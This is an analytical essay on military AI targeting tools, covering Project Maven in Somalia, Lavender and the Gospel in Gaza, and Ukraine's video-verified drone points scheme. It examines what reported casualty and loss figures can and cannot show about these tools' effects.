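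*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, reports that the software reached Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December 2017. Shabibi's source is *Project Maven*, a 2026 book by the journalist Katrina Manson. In Somalia, the software went to Baledogle, an air base where US special forces were stationed.

In unfamiliar terrain and uncertain conditions, the first models detected objects with an accuracy below 30 percent, and sometimes below 10 percent, according to Manson's book. These figures do not appear to refer to Somalia in particular, and the models may have worked better there because the developers had first trained them on thousands of hours of drone video from the country. A single accuracy figure also does not distinguish missed objects from false detections. An analyst is no worse off than without the software if it misses a truck, but may look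 in the wrong place if it labels a fruit stall as a truck.

On the night of 26 October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Islamic State's leader, Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most of their surveillance was pointed at the compound. About 300 metres away, a man named Barakat was riding home from an olive press with two friends. Maven detected their vehicle, which human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in a helicopter attack. It killed both friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat lost his right arm and part of the use of his left hand. The US military rejected his claim. It opened a second review after reporting by NPR, the American public radio network, but never released the results.

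If Manson's account is right, the software worked as its designers intended, because there was a vehicle on the road, but finding a vehicle does not show who is inside. Barisha would have counted as a success in a test of how well the software finds vehicles. The strike is also one of the few where outsiders can reasonably guess what would have happened without the software. The observers had not noticed the vehicle, so the three men might well have driven home.

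### Somalia before and after December 2017

The United States has attacked targets in Somalia since 2007, mostly members of al-Shabaab, an Islamist group fighting the Somali government. Airwars records these attacks and the civilians whom local sources report as killed or injured. In November 2026, Airwars and The Intercept, an American news site, jointly published Shabibi's comparison of the two years before Maven reached Somalia with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of the article, gives the main figures, from which the deaths per strike in the table are calculated.

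| | Two years up to December 2017 | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, but 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians even at the earlier rate of deaths per strike. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher death toll per strike accounts for about 19.

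The evidence that strikes became more dangerous to civilians is fairly weak. About 9 of 64 strikes (one in seven) harmed civilians in the earlier period, compared with about 31 of 153 (one in five) in the later one. If the risk had been the same in both periods, chance would produce a gap at least this large roughly one time in four. A few strikes with many deaths could also account for much of the change in deaths per strike.

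The number of strikes rose for reasons unrelated to software. In March 2017 President Donald Trump designated part of Somalia an area of active hostilities. Until then, commanders had needed near certainty that the target was present and that they would not harm civilians. The designation loosened these rules and let officers further down the chain of command approve strikes. The military also came to rely more on private contractors. The Intercept's article lists all of these changes and acknowledges that drawing significant conclusions about AI's role is "nigh impossible", because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it.

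The comparison also does not cleanly separate the old rules from the new ones, let alone the effect of the software from the effect of the rules, because about nine months of the two "before" years fell under the looser rules.

Airwars' records may also have changed. According to Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British non-profit newsroom, originally gathered much of the information on strikes before 2019. The change of researchers came in the middle of the "after" period and could have affected how many deaths were recorded. The same page estimates that declared or likely US actions have killed 91 to 167 civilians since 2007. The November analysis has a minimum of 104 for only four of those years, so it must have used a broader rule, probably by including weaker allegations. The comparison may still be valid, but the result could differ under the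 stricter rule.

### Can the totals show what the software did?

*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, The Intercept's version of the article, states that there is no evidence for advocates' claims that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. This is a fair reply. Palantir told the journalists that Maven's "superior technology" was critical to protecting civilians, but that is an assertion, not a measurement. However, the Somali figures also give no good evidence that Maven increased harm.

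The invented numbers below show why. Suppose strikes on remote camps kill 0.25 civilians each on average, and strikes near people's homes kill one each. Before the software arrives, commanders carry out 60 strikes, a fifth of them near homes. Afterwards they carry out 150. Each of the last three rows describes a different effect of the software.

| | Remote strikes | Strikes near homes | Civilians killed | Killed per strike |
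|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 48 × 0.25 = 12 | 12 × 1 = 12 | 24 | 0.40 |
| After, if the software has no effect | 96 × 0.25 = 24 | 54 × 1 = 54 | 78 | 0.52 |
| After, if it prevents a fifth of deaths | 70 × 0.2 = 14 | 80 × 0.8 = 64 | 78 | 0.52 |
| After, if it makes every strike 30% deadlier | 120 × 0.325 = 39 | 30 × 1.3 = 39 | 78 | 0.52 |

An outsider who sees only the totals cannot tell the last three rows apart. In the second row, deaths per strike rise by 30 percent because looser rules let commanders bomb near homes more often, and the software has no effect. In the third row, the software saves lives, but commanders use the looser rules so freely that deaths per strike still rise. The software does harm only in the last row, where the mix of strikes has not changed.

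The software could also have raised the death toll by finding more targets. Maven was meant partly to find targets and speed up attacks on them, and The Intercept notes that the rise in strikes is consistent with this. Commanders might then have carried out strikes they would otherwise never have considered, as apparently happened at Barisha. A study that looked only at deaths per strike would miss this effect, because the software could add strikes without changing that rate.

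To separate these possibilities, a researcher would need a record of each strike that included:

- whether staff used Maven, and whether it found the target or only confirmed what an analyst had already seen;
- which rules applied and who gave the approval;
- how close the target was to homes;
- what happened to civilians, assessed in the same way throughout.

With such records, the researcher could compare strikes with and without Maven in the same months, under the same rules and in similar places. That comparison would still not isolate Maven's effect if staff used the software mainly for difficult targets. Outsiders could make a cruder comparison using public data. April to November 2017 is a better baseline than the full two years because the looser rules were in force but the software was not yet in use. However, that period would probably contain too few strikes to detect anything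 but a very large effect.

### Africa Command's own count

None of this is useful unless the record of civilian harm is reliable. The official figures for Somalia come from Africa Command (AFRICOM), the US headquarters for most of Africa. According to The Intercept (2020), AFRICOM maintained in February 2020 that hundreds of airstrikes and commando raids over more than a decade had caused only two civilian casualties, a woman and a child killed in an airstrike near El Buur on 1 April 2018. It acknowledged a few more later in 2020.

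AFRICOM's internal documents showed that in the first six months of 2019 it had tracked seven reports of American and allied attacks that allegedly killed or wounded at least 18 civilians. It admitted none of them at the time. These allegations are not proof, and al-Shabaab has an interest in blaming American aircraft. But two civilian deaths in more than a decade would be an extraordinarily low toll for a campaign conducted largely from the air, in places investigators seldom visit. AFRICOM's press releases rarely mentioned civilian casualties. It began noting reports of them in 2019, in a release issued hours before Amnesty International published an investigation, according to The Nation's *Death From Above*.

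If Shabibi had used AFRICOM's figures from early 2020, he would have found no civilian deaths before Maven and two afterwards. Both AFRICOM's and Airwars' figures rise, but neither set is enough to establish the cause. Airwars' figures are much higher because they include deaths that local people report, while AFRICOM includes only those that its own review accepts. Airwars' records have gaps too. Of the 276 strikes and ground operations it counted in Trump's first term, the military officially confirmed 205, according to Garowe Online's *Under Trump, US military Ops in Somalia caused mass civilian deaths*. Other forces may have carried out some of the rest.

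The United States is now bombing Somalia more often than ever. *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that AFRICOM had acknowledged 106 airstrikes that year by 3 December 2026. Common Dreams reported that the annual record in Trump's first term was 63, set in 2019. In 2025 AFRICOM stopped publishing its estimates of casualties and possible harm to civilians, so anyone who repeats Shabibi's comparison for these years will have no official count to compare with the local reports.

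## Gaza: AI-generated targets, disputed deaths and the strength of Hamas

There are far more figures for the war in Gaza than for the strikes in Somalia, and informed people dispute nearly all of them. On 7 October 2023 Hamas, the Islamist group that ran the Gaza Strip, led an attack on southern Israel in which militants killed around 1,200 people and took about 250 hostages. Israel bombed and then invaded Gaza, and the war continued, apart from two truces, until a ceasefire in October 2025. *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (Brumfiel, 2023) reports that Israeli forces had struck more than 22,000 targets by mid-December 2023. The military said AI was helping it select many of them.

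### What Israel set out to do

In October 2023 the Israeli government said it would destroy Hamas's military force and its ability to govern, bring the hostages home, and make sure Gaza could not threaten Israel again.

| Aim | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Bring the hostages home | Achieved, though many came back dead; Israel recovered the last body in January 2026 |
| Destroy Hamas's military force | Hamas is much weaker and has agreed to give up its weapons, but has not yet done so |
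| End Hamas's rule | Hamas still collects taxes and pays salaries; a Palestinian committee is supposed to replace it |
| Remove the threat from Gaza | Depends on disarmament and on who controls Gaza afterwards |

The return of the hostages was the easiest aim to check, because Israel had a list of names. Israeli soldiers rescued only eight hostages alive. Nearly all the other survivors came home through negotiated releases, which Hamas might or might not have agreed to without the military pressure.

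Hamas has promised to disarm but has not yet done so. At the end of July 2026 it accepted a US-backed plan on condition that Israel stopped fighting and withdrew (Naharnet, *Hamas agrees to disarm if Israel ends hostilities, withdraws from Gaza*, 2026). An Israeli political source said the plan did not "satisfactorily" secure full demilitarisation (Al-Monitor, *Hamas agrees to disarm under Trump plan, but no word from Israel*, 2026), and Israel took its security concerns to the White House (Mednick, *Israel says it has serious concerns with Hamas disarmament deal*, 2026). In late November Israel agreed to let an international force into Gaza. Hamas repeated its commitment the next day and accused Israel of still violating the ceasefire (*Hamas Says It’s Committed to US-Backed Disarmament Proposal*, 2026).

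In *Hamas survived Israel's military assault*, Crissy and Halabi (2026) found in August that the group had lost much of its leadership and strength but was still recruiting. The figure Israeli officials have most often given as evidence of progress is the number of fighters killed, but none of the four aims includes such a number.

### The Gospel and Lavender

Journalists and campaigners have described two Israeli decision-support systems in detail. The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposes buildings and other structures as targets. Human Rights Watch (2024) says these include tunnels, the family homes of suspected militants, and "power targets". Intelligence analysts told the press that power targets are civilian buildings the military attacks to shock people into putting pressure on Hamas.

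*‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by the Israeli-Palestinian news site +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call, relied on six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. They said the Lavender software rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be active in the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group.

Human Rights Watch thinks the method is positive unlabelled learning. Developers give the software data on people whom the military already believes to be militants and on a much larger population that nobody has labelled. The software finds features more common in the first group, then gives a high score to anyone else who has many of them. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, lists examples such as belonging to a chat group with a known militant, or often changing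 phones and addresses. Officers then choose the score above which a person may become a target.

The officers made four claims about how the military used Lavender in the first weeks of the war:

- At its peak, the software marked 37,000 people as suspected militants, most of them junior.
- The military knew that about 10 percent of the names were wrong.
- One officer spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly checking that the person was a man.
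- Commanders allowed strikes on junior suspects to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians each.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) deny most of this. The IDF told the Guardian that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and that the military used no AI system that tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist. This denial is hard to reconcile with a February 2023 talk in which the head of data science at Unit 8200 described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". Human Rights Watch believes the tool was either Lavender or something built on the same technology. The military may mean that software only makes suggestions and an analyst makes the identification.

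In a longer account, the IDF (2024, updated October 2026) writes that an analyst must independently examine each suggestion, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target, and an operational commander must then weigh the expected civilian harm of that strike before deciding. It also writes that analysts may not rely on either tool alone.

Both sides agree that a person approved every strike, but they disagree about how much that person did. One officer could get through 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour shifts at 20 seconds each, but would need more than 18 years of full-time work at an hour each. The military could be describing its rules accurately and the officers could still be right about the first weeks, especially since people tend to accept a machine's advice. Records of how long analysts spent on each name would settle the matter, but the military has not published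 any. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims without access to the systems. It adds that the evidence suggests the military used AI more for speed than for accuracy.

### What a 10 percent error rate means

If 10 percent of the 37,000 names were wrong, Lavender marked 3,700 people who were not militants. According to +972 Magazine, staff arrived at the 10 percent figure by checking a random sample of several hundred names about two weeks into the war. If the sample was 300 names, sampling error would put the true rate between about 6.6 and 13.4 percent, or 2,400 to 5,000 people.

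The sample also covered only the list as it stood at that time. One officer, whom the magazine calls B., said that on days without enough targets the staff attacked people with lower scores. Adding people with weaker evidence against them normally raises the share of mistakes. The features may also have become less reliable, because changing phones and addresses, which is suspicious in peacetime, is normal for families fleeing bombs.

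The rate depends even more on who counts as a militant. The check on the sample tested for affiliation with Hamas, which also ran Gaza's police and civil defence. B. said the definition was sometimes broader, and the software then marked police officers and civil defence workers. Another source said the developers had included such people in the training data. The invented figures below show one list judged by two definitions.

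| Who is on the list | Number | Militant, broad definition | Militant, narrow definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of a military wing | 26,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Police, civil defence and occasional helpers | 7,300 | Yes | No |
| People with no connection | 3,700 | No | No |
| Error rate | | 10% | 30% |

MACV's staff faced a similar choice in 1967 when deciding whether to count Viet Cong militiamen in the enemy's strength. In Gaza, the definition also affected whom the military could attack.

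Even with a correct name, officers still had to find the person. They linked each suspect to a phone and a family home, and a tracking system called "Where's Daddy?" alerted them when he seemed to have arrived there. The sources said that common mistakes came from men who had passed their phone to a son or brother, and that some targets had left home by the time the bomb fell. In a hypothetical case, if the name is right 90 percent of the time, the phone is still with its owner 85 percent of the time, and he is still at home when the bomb lands 85 percent of the time, the strike kills the intended militant about 65 percent of the time.

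The error rate also doesn't count the other people in the house. An officer called A. gave the example of one Hamas member at home with ten civilians. If the military carried out 1,000 such strikes and 100 of the names were wrong, it would kill 10,100 civilians, including the 100 people misidentified. With a perfect list, it would skip those 100 houses and kill 9,000. Removing every error would prevent about one civilian death in nine, because most of the deaths result from the decision to bomb people at home with their families.

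### Counting dead fighters

Israeli officials have published many totals for fighters killed. *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*, an August 2025 investigation by +972 Magazine, Local Call and the Guardian, collected most of these totals and compared them with an internal military database.

| Date | Fighters killed | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | More than 10,000 | Implied by a senior Israeli security official |
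| December 2023 | 7,860 | Israeli military assessment for the government |
| February 2024 | 13,000, then 12,000 a week later | Israeli military |
| February 2024 | About 6,000 | Hamas official in Qatar |
| August 2024 | 17,000 | Israeli military |
| October 2024 | 14,000 "with high probability" | Israeli military |
| December 2024 | About 6,500 | Hamas and Islamic Jihad officials |
| January 2025 | 20,000 | Israel's chief of staff |
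| May 2025 | 8,900 | Israel's internal database |
| By October 2025 | At least 22,000 | Israeli military |
| January 2026 | About 25,000 | Israeli military |

The Hamas official's figure comes from Firstpost's *12,000 Hamas fighters killed in Gaza war*. The last two Israeli totals come from Fabian's *IDF believes 70,000 Gazans killed in war, as claimed by Hamas* and The Jerusalem Post. The Israeli total fell three times in the first year, which can happen to a running total of deaths only if someone corrects it or counts differently.

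The database belongs to Israel's Military Intelligence Directorate and lists 47,653 people whom the directorate considered active in the two groups' military wings. Each death it records as certain is supported by a specific piece of intelligence. In May 2025 it showed 7,330 certain deaths and 1,570 probable ones. Intelligence sources told the journalists that many of the higher totals given in public probably came from an older tally by the army's Southern Command, which had no list of names. An official security source said that early in the war the military relied on commanders who would report, for example, that they had killed five terrorists.

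Their reports were often wrong. One battalion in Rafah killed about 100 people and recorded them as terrorists, but an officer who served in it said all but two had been unarmed. The newspaper *Haaretz* found that one division reported killing 200 "terrorists", of whom the military could verify only 10 as members of Hamas. An intelligence source said people were "promoted to the rank of terrorist after their death". Unit 8200's commander circulated a daily "war dashboard" of militants killed. Itzhak Brik, a retired Israeli general, said that treating deaths as success had led the army to lie about them. American officers in Vietnam had similar reasons to inflate their counts.

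The database probably undercounts, because it leaves out fighters whose bodies nobody could identify and gunmen who belonged to neither group. For the chief of staff's 20,000 to be right, however, it would have to be missing more than 11,000 dead fighters, which is more than it recorded. Israel Hayom (2024) reported from a classified Southern Command briefing that the military had conclusively identified 10,000 of the 17,000 fighters it then claimed to have killed. Eight months later the database had fewer certain deaths than that, so the command and the intelligence directorate must have had different standards for a confirmed death.

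The count by Hamas and Islamic Jihad officials is close to the one in the military's database, even though the two sides have opposite interests. This agreement makes the lower range more credible, but the counts are not fully independent, because the military took its list of names from the groups' captured documents. It is also odd that the Hamas figures rose by only about 500 between February and December 2024, while the health ministry's total for all deaths rose by more than 15,000.

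When the journalists first asked about the database, the military did not dispute their figures. Three weeks later, it said the figures were incorrect but did not provide different ones.

The dispute continued on a smaller scale after the ceasefire. In July 2026 The Jerusalem Post's *IDF killed over 400 Hamas, Palestinian Islamic Jihad terrorists since October* put the number of fighters killed at around 420, and said that at least half of the people killed in those nine months were probably combatants. But the health ministry had already counted nearly 1,000 deaths by mid-June, according to AP's *Palestinian death toll in Gaza tops 73,000* (2026). Fighters would then be about two-fifths of the dead at most, so the newspaper must have assumed either more fighters or fewer deaths. *Israel har dræbt omkring 500 terrorister under våbenhvilen i Gaza* (Confino, 2026) put the Israeli figure at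 about 500 by late September.

### How many fighters remain

Hamas had an estimated 25,000 to 30,000 fighters before the war, according to DW. US intelligence estimated that it had recruited another 15,000 during the war. The table subtracts different counts of the dead from those figures.

| Fighters before the war | Recruits | Killed | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 15,000 | 8,900 (database) | 36,100 |
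| 30,000 | 15,000 | 20,000 (chief of staff) | 25,000 |
| 25,000 | 15,000 | 22,000 (military, by October 2025) | 18,000 |

These limits are rough. Ignoring prisoners and badly wounded fighters pushes them up, while subtracting dead members of Islamic Jihad from a force that did not include that group pushes them down. Hamas gained fighters during two years of war if the database is right, but lost up to about a quarter of its strength if the public totals are. Whether Israel reached the crossover point therefore depends on which of its own counts is right.

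The number of fighters alone is a poor measure of what they could do. A recruit with a few weeks' training does not replace a battalion commander, and Israel destroyed much of the equipment and many of the tunnels that the pre-war force had relied on. The records of senior deaths are also unclear. According to the August 2025 investigation, Israel had killed most of the two groups' senior command, but the database recorded only 100 to 300 deaths among 750 senior Hamas members. The first claim may refer to a much smaller group at the top.

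Israel also tracks a narrower goal, killing the people who attacked it on 7 October. In October 2026 its military intelligence chief told ministers that two-thirds of them were dead and 2,000 remained, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF intelligence chief*. That implies about 6,000 attackers and 4,000 deaths. The military says it killed 1,600 militants inside Israel during the attack, which would leave around 2,400 killed since.

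### How many people have died

Gaza's health ministry, part of the Hamas-run administration, publishes the main count of all deaths. Hospitals and morgues record the bodies that reach them, and the ministry has also taken reports from families. Its total was 71,667 in late January 2026 and 74,812 on 5 December, according to WAFA's *Gaza death toll surges to 74,812 since onset of Israeli aggression* (2026).

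New killings account for less than half of that increase. Anadolu Ajansı's *İsrail'in Gazze'de 422 günde ateşkesi 6 bin 600 kez ihlal ettiği* (2026) reports that Gaza's media office counted 1,746 deaths from Israeli attacks in the first 422 days of the ceasefire. More than 450 of those deaths had happened by late January, so at least 1,800 of the deaths added since then are probably of people who died earlier, such as those whose bodies rescuers have since found under rubble.

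Critics have said that the ministry overstates the death toll. Israel Hayom (2025) summarised their complaints that the list includes natural deaths, does not separate fighters from civilians, and exaggerates the number of women and children. Israel also says that some of the dead were killed by Hamas or by Palestinian rockets that fell short. The military says about 13 percent of the rockets misfired in the first months, but this does not show what share of the deaths they caused. After subtracting such deaths, the Israeli research centre ICGS estimates that between 1 and 1.7 civilians were killed for every fighter.

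Israel's official position on the death toll is unclear. In January 2026 a senior military official told reporters that the army believed around 70,000 Gazans had died, not including bodies under the rubble. The military's spokesman then wrote that the figures did not "reflect official IDF data", according to DW. The military said it was working on a breakdown of fighters and civilians but gave no date. Gaza's health ministry has names and identity numbers for more than 90 percent of the bodies on its list, so outsiders can check the list in a way they cannot check Israel's totals for fighters killed.

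A list of bodies misses people whom nobody found or reported. Capture-recapture uses the overlap between separate lists to estimate how many people are missing from all of them. Suppose 600 people are on a hospital list, 500 are on a list that families filled in online, and 300 are on both. The hospitals recorded 300 of the 500 people whom families reported, or 60 percent. If they also recorded 60 percent of all deaths, the total is 1,000. The two lists together contain 800 different people, so 200 are on neither.

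The calculation assumes that being on one list does not change a person's chance of being on the other. If a hospital death also makes a family more likely to report it, the overlap is too large and the estimate too low. If families mostly go online to report people who never reached a hospital, the overlap is too small and the estimate too high. Spelling mistakes can also raise the estimate. If they cause analysts to miss 50 of the 300 shared names, it rises from 1,000 to 1,200.

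A third list helps researchers detect such links. In a 2025 article in *The Lancet*, Zeina Jamaluddine and colleagues used hospital records, an online survey and social media obituaries to estimate that 64,260 people had died from injuries by 30 June 2024, with an uncertainty range of about 55,300 to 78,500. The ministry's total for the same date was 37,877, so by their estimate it had missed about 41 percent of these deaths.

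Household surveys estimate deaths without relying on lists of the dead. Interviewers visit a sample of families, ask who lived there before the war, and record what happened to each person. If a sample covers 10,000 people out of 2.2 million, each death in it stands for about 220. Michael Spagat and colleagues surveyed 2,000 households around the start of January 2025 and estimated 75,200 violent deaths up to then, with a margin of error from 63,600 to 86,800. The ministry had recorded a little under two-thirds of that number. The survey also misses some deaths, because interviewers cannot question a family with no survivors. In the first month of the war alone, more than half of the dead came from 1,340 families, and the bombing wiped out many of those families.

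The two methods have different weaknesses, but both put the ministry's total well below the real one. Adding the same percentage to today's total would be wrong, because the ministry has kept adding earlier deaths and the gap has probably narrowed.

Spagat's survey can also be used to check the claims about how many fighters died. It found that women, children and elderly people were about 56 percent of the violent deaths, which leaves 44 percent for younger men. If 25,000 of 70,000 dead were fighters, or 36 percent, then about four in five of the younger men who died would have been fighters. The database's figure of 8,900, from when the ministry's total was 53,000, implies fewer than two in five. Both shares are possible, but under the first, only about one in five of the younger men killed were not fighters, and that group would have to include all the male police officers, medics, shopkeepers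 and fathers who died in the bombing without being fighters.

The August 2025 investigation used the same method, subtracting the 8,900 fighters from the 53,000 dead, and concluded that at least 83 percent were civilians. "At least" is too strong, because the sources said that the database missed some fighters. If the true number of dead fighters was twice as high, the civilian share would be about 66 percent.

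### Looser rules and faster software

None of these counts shows whether Lavender or the Gospel increased civilian deaths, because, as in Somalia, the rules and the tools changed at about the same time. *‘A Mass Assassination Factory’* (Abraham, 2023) attributes the destruction to wider permission to bomb non-military targets, looser limits on civilian deaths, and AI, without separating their effects. Similarly, an expert told the Washington Post, in an article republished by the NZ Herald, that a higher tolerance for civilian deaths and faster targeting had together raised the toll. The military replied that its tools had, "if anything", reduced civilian harm, but it gave no figures for comparison.

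The two causes are hard to separate even in principle, because each multiplies the other. The table uses invented numbers of civilian deaths.

| | Rules allow 1 civilian death per strike | Rules allow 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff find 100 targets by hand | 100 | 1,000 |
| Staff find 1,000 targets with software | 1,000 | 10,000 |

The software alone adds 900 deaths and the looser rules alone add 900, but together they add 9,900. The other 8,100 occur only when the two are combined, so there is no single correct share to attribute to the software.

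The officers' accounts leave the timing uncertain too. According to +972 Magazine, the army approved the automatic use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war. But one officer, E., said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only the first week or two and then stopped to save bombs. If both are right, the two periods barely overlapped, and many of the early deaths came from strikes on targets that staff had not automatically accepted from Lavender. Other officers described a longer period, and Human Rights Watch could not document when or where the military used the tools.

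A very high civilian share of deaths apparently did not require using Lavender to mass-produce junior targets to bomb at home. +972 Magazine's sources said in April 2024 that the army was no longer doing this. Data from ACLED, an organisation that tracks armed conflict, nevertheless implied that about 15 of every 16 people killed between March and September 2025 were civilians, according to The Guardian's *Civilians made up 15 of every 16 people killed by Israel* (2025). That share would be lower if some of the dead were unidentified fighters.

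The best evidence may be in the military's own files. B. said officers could kill up to fifteen civilians for each junior suspect in the first week, and that this limit then fell to five and later rose again. If Lavender or the tools around it stayed the same while the limit changed, the military could measure the limit's effect by comparing civilian deaths per strike before and after each change. It could also measure the effect of a longer list by using the days when officers lowered the required score. Families were fleeing south in the same weeks, which would complicate both comparisons.

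## Ukraine: verified drone hits and the goal of 50,000 Russian losses a month

Ukraine asks its drone units for video of the strikes they claim, and analysts check it before crediting the units, whereas Israel's early totals for Gaza relied partly on field commanders' reports. Russia launched its full-scale invasion in February 2022, and in January 2026 the Ukrainian government set a goal of inflicting 50,000 Russian losses a month. Its evidence for these losses is far better than MACV's was in Vietnam, but the goal depends on the same reasoning as MACV's crossover point.

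### The goal and its wording

According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Ukraine turns war into a video game*, a reprint of a Washington Post report, President Volodymyr Zelensky called about 50,000 Russian losses a month the "optimal level" because Russia would then lose more soldiers than it could send as reinforcements. On 20 January the new defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, told reporters that he wanted to "impose costs on Russia that it cannot bear" and so "force peace through strength", as Protz reported in *Ukraine aims to inflict up to 50,000 casualties on Russia per month*.

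The stated aim is therefore peace. The strategy works only if Ukraine can inflict 50,000 losses a month, Russia cannot replace that many soldiers, and the shortage makes the Kremlin accept terms. Video of drone strikes can provide evidence only about the losses.

Fedorov also gave a starting point, saying that in December 2025 "35,000 were killed" and that Ukraine had verified all of them on video. Officials and reporters have since described such figures in several other ways. Rushton's *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January* (2026) gives the October wording, and Radio Svoboda's *У Міноборони назвали втрати армії РФ від початку листопада* gives the November one.

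| When and who | Figure | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026, Fedorov | 35,000 in December 2025 | Killed |
| Spring 2026, defence officials | More than 35,200 in a month | Incapacitated or killed |
| October 2026, General Staff | 46,230 in September | Killed or irrecoverably wounded |
| October 2026, Defence Ministry | 302,000 by drones since January | Killed or severely wounded |
| November 2026, Defence Ministry | More than 2,000 a day | Killed and wounded |

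A soldier who returns to his unit after a month in hospital belongs in the last row but not in the first. Whether he belongs in the rows between depends on how officials define "severely". Journalists and translators may have caused some of the variation, but "killed" was probably an exaggeration from the start, judging by Russian death records that hackers obtained in the autumn.

### From a drone's camera to the Brave1 Market

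A Ukrainian unit that wants credit for a strike goes through these steps:

1. The unit films the attack. An exploding drone stops transmitting on impact, so a surveillance drone films the result. Each claim needs at least two supporting videos.
2. Soldiers upload the videos to Delta, the software that Ukrainian forces use to combine drone cameras, satellite images, sensors and reports from the front into one picture of the battlefield.
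3. Analysts at Brave1, the government's defence technology agency, watch the videos and decide whether the drone destroyed the target or only hit it.
4. The unit receives points under a scheme called the Army of Drones Bonus, or ePoints.
5. The unit spends its points on Brave1 Market, a government website that sells drones, ground robots and electronic warfare equipment.

Units ordered $1 billion of equipment in the market's first year, according to *Ukraine offers fivefold reward points to military units for downing jet drones* (Laichter, 2026). The Defence Ministry also publishes rankings of units by points.

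Video verification is a much better check than a superior asking for a body count over the radio, but it has limits. A video of a man lying still in a field often cannot show whether he is dead or will fight again. Two units may film the same body. The people who check the claims also work for the government that set the goal. Fedorov, who launched the points scheme as minister for digital transformation, now runs the ministry that reports the results.

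The footage is also used to train software to recognise tanks, artillery, infantry and drones. Avengers Labs, a platform that Delta's developers built for this training, holds about five million labelled battlefield images, most of them from Delta. Averre (2026), in *Ukraine kept its battlefield receipts for allied cashback*, reports that an existing Avengers system analyses more than 100,000 video streams a month, and that Ukraine has given Britain and Denmark access to the platform to train their own systems.

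Points may affect what this software learns, because units have a reason to upload successful strikes on valuable targets and much less reason to upload misses. Models trained mainly on such clips would see few examples of a pilot pursuing the wrong target. Delta also collects live feeds, which should reduce the problem. The published loss totals do not count separately the strikes in which software found the target, so they cannot show how many Russian losses are due to AI.

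### What a soldier is worth

Brave1 adjusts the points for each kind of target as the government's priorities change. BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points*, from 2025, lists 40 points for a destroyed tank, 20 for a damaged one and up to 50 for a multiple rocket launcher. The reward for an infantryman had by then risen from 2 points to 6, and in September 2025 the ministry doubled it to 12.

If the tank's value stayed the same, a crew that once had to hit twenty soldiers to earn as many points as one tank now needed to hit fewer than four. The ministry keeps the current values secret. Capturing a soldier earns ten times as many points as killing one, because Ukraine can exchange prisoners. Since April 2026, a Russian drone operator has been worth twice as many points as an infantryman. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Updated e-Points system* describes extending the system to snipers,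 mobile air defence crews and army aviation, and adding a bonus for new ways of using drones. On 4 December 2026 the ministry announced that short-range air defence units would earn five times as many points for shooting down a jet-powered attack drone as for a propeller-driven one.

"When we change the point values, we can see how motivation changes," Fedorov told the BBC. The Washington Post gave the doubled reward part of the credit for high Russian losses in the spring. This is plausible, but several other things at about the same time would also have raised the count. Andrii Hrytseniuk, the head of Brave1, said the points were changed because Russian commanders had pulled their vehicles back and were sending small groups of infantry forward. Those groups gave the pilots more soldiers to hit, whatever the reward. Russian losses also tend to rise in autumn and winter, when there are fewer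 leaves to hide under. And a higher reward gives units a reason to film and submit kills they might not have recorded before, which raises the count even if the number of kills stays the same.

There is little public evidence that units cheat. The BBC contacted more than a dozen units and got mixed answers. One soldier, Dymytro, complained in 2025 that units spent too much time trying to claim each other's hits, and that some deliberately attacked vehicles others had already disabled, but he gave no figures.

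In the Lieber Institute's *Ready Soldier One* (2025), two US Army lawyers noted that reports on the scheme did not specify whether units had to submit all their footage, so a unit might leave out a questionable strike. They added that a unit might attack on incomplete intelligence to earn points. On balance, they thought the scheme would help soldiers obey the law, because it creates a record that investigators can examine.

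### Two counts of Russian losses

Ukraine's Defence Ministry publishes a count of drone strikes, each with a video in Delta. The General Staff publishes a separate count of Russian losses from all weapons, which it describes as an estimate in its daily reports.

| Month | General Staff, all weapons | Verified on video |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | – | 35,000 |
| March 2026 | – | Almost 34,000 by drones, the highest month up to October |
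| September 2026 | 46,230 | 32,739 by drones |
| October 2026 | 49,040 with three days left | – |
| November 2026 | 27,250 in 13 days | – |

The October figure comes from *Russia’s October losses hit record high of 49,040 with three days left* (Murdoch, 2026). At that pace, the full month's total would be between 52,000 and 54,000. The November figure is the difference between the totals in two daily reports from the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, *Total russian combat losses in Ukraine as of November 12, 2026* (2026) and the report of 25 November. It averages about 2,100 a day, or 63,000 in a 30-day month.

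Ukraine reached its goal in October by the General Staff's count, but by the video count it was no closer in September than when Fedorov announced the goal. It was perhaps further away, although his 35,000 may include losses from other weapons. Drones accounted for about 70 percent of the General Staff's September total. The other 13,491 losses presumably came from artillery, mines, bombs and rifles, and the ministry does not claim to have a video of each. Readers told that Ukraine verifies its figures on video could easily assume that the videos cover all of the more than 50,000 Russian losses reported for a month.

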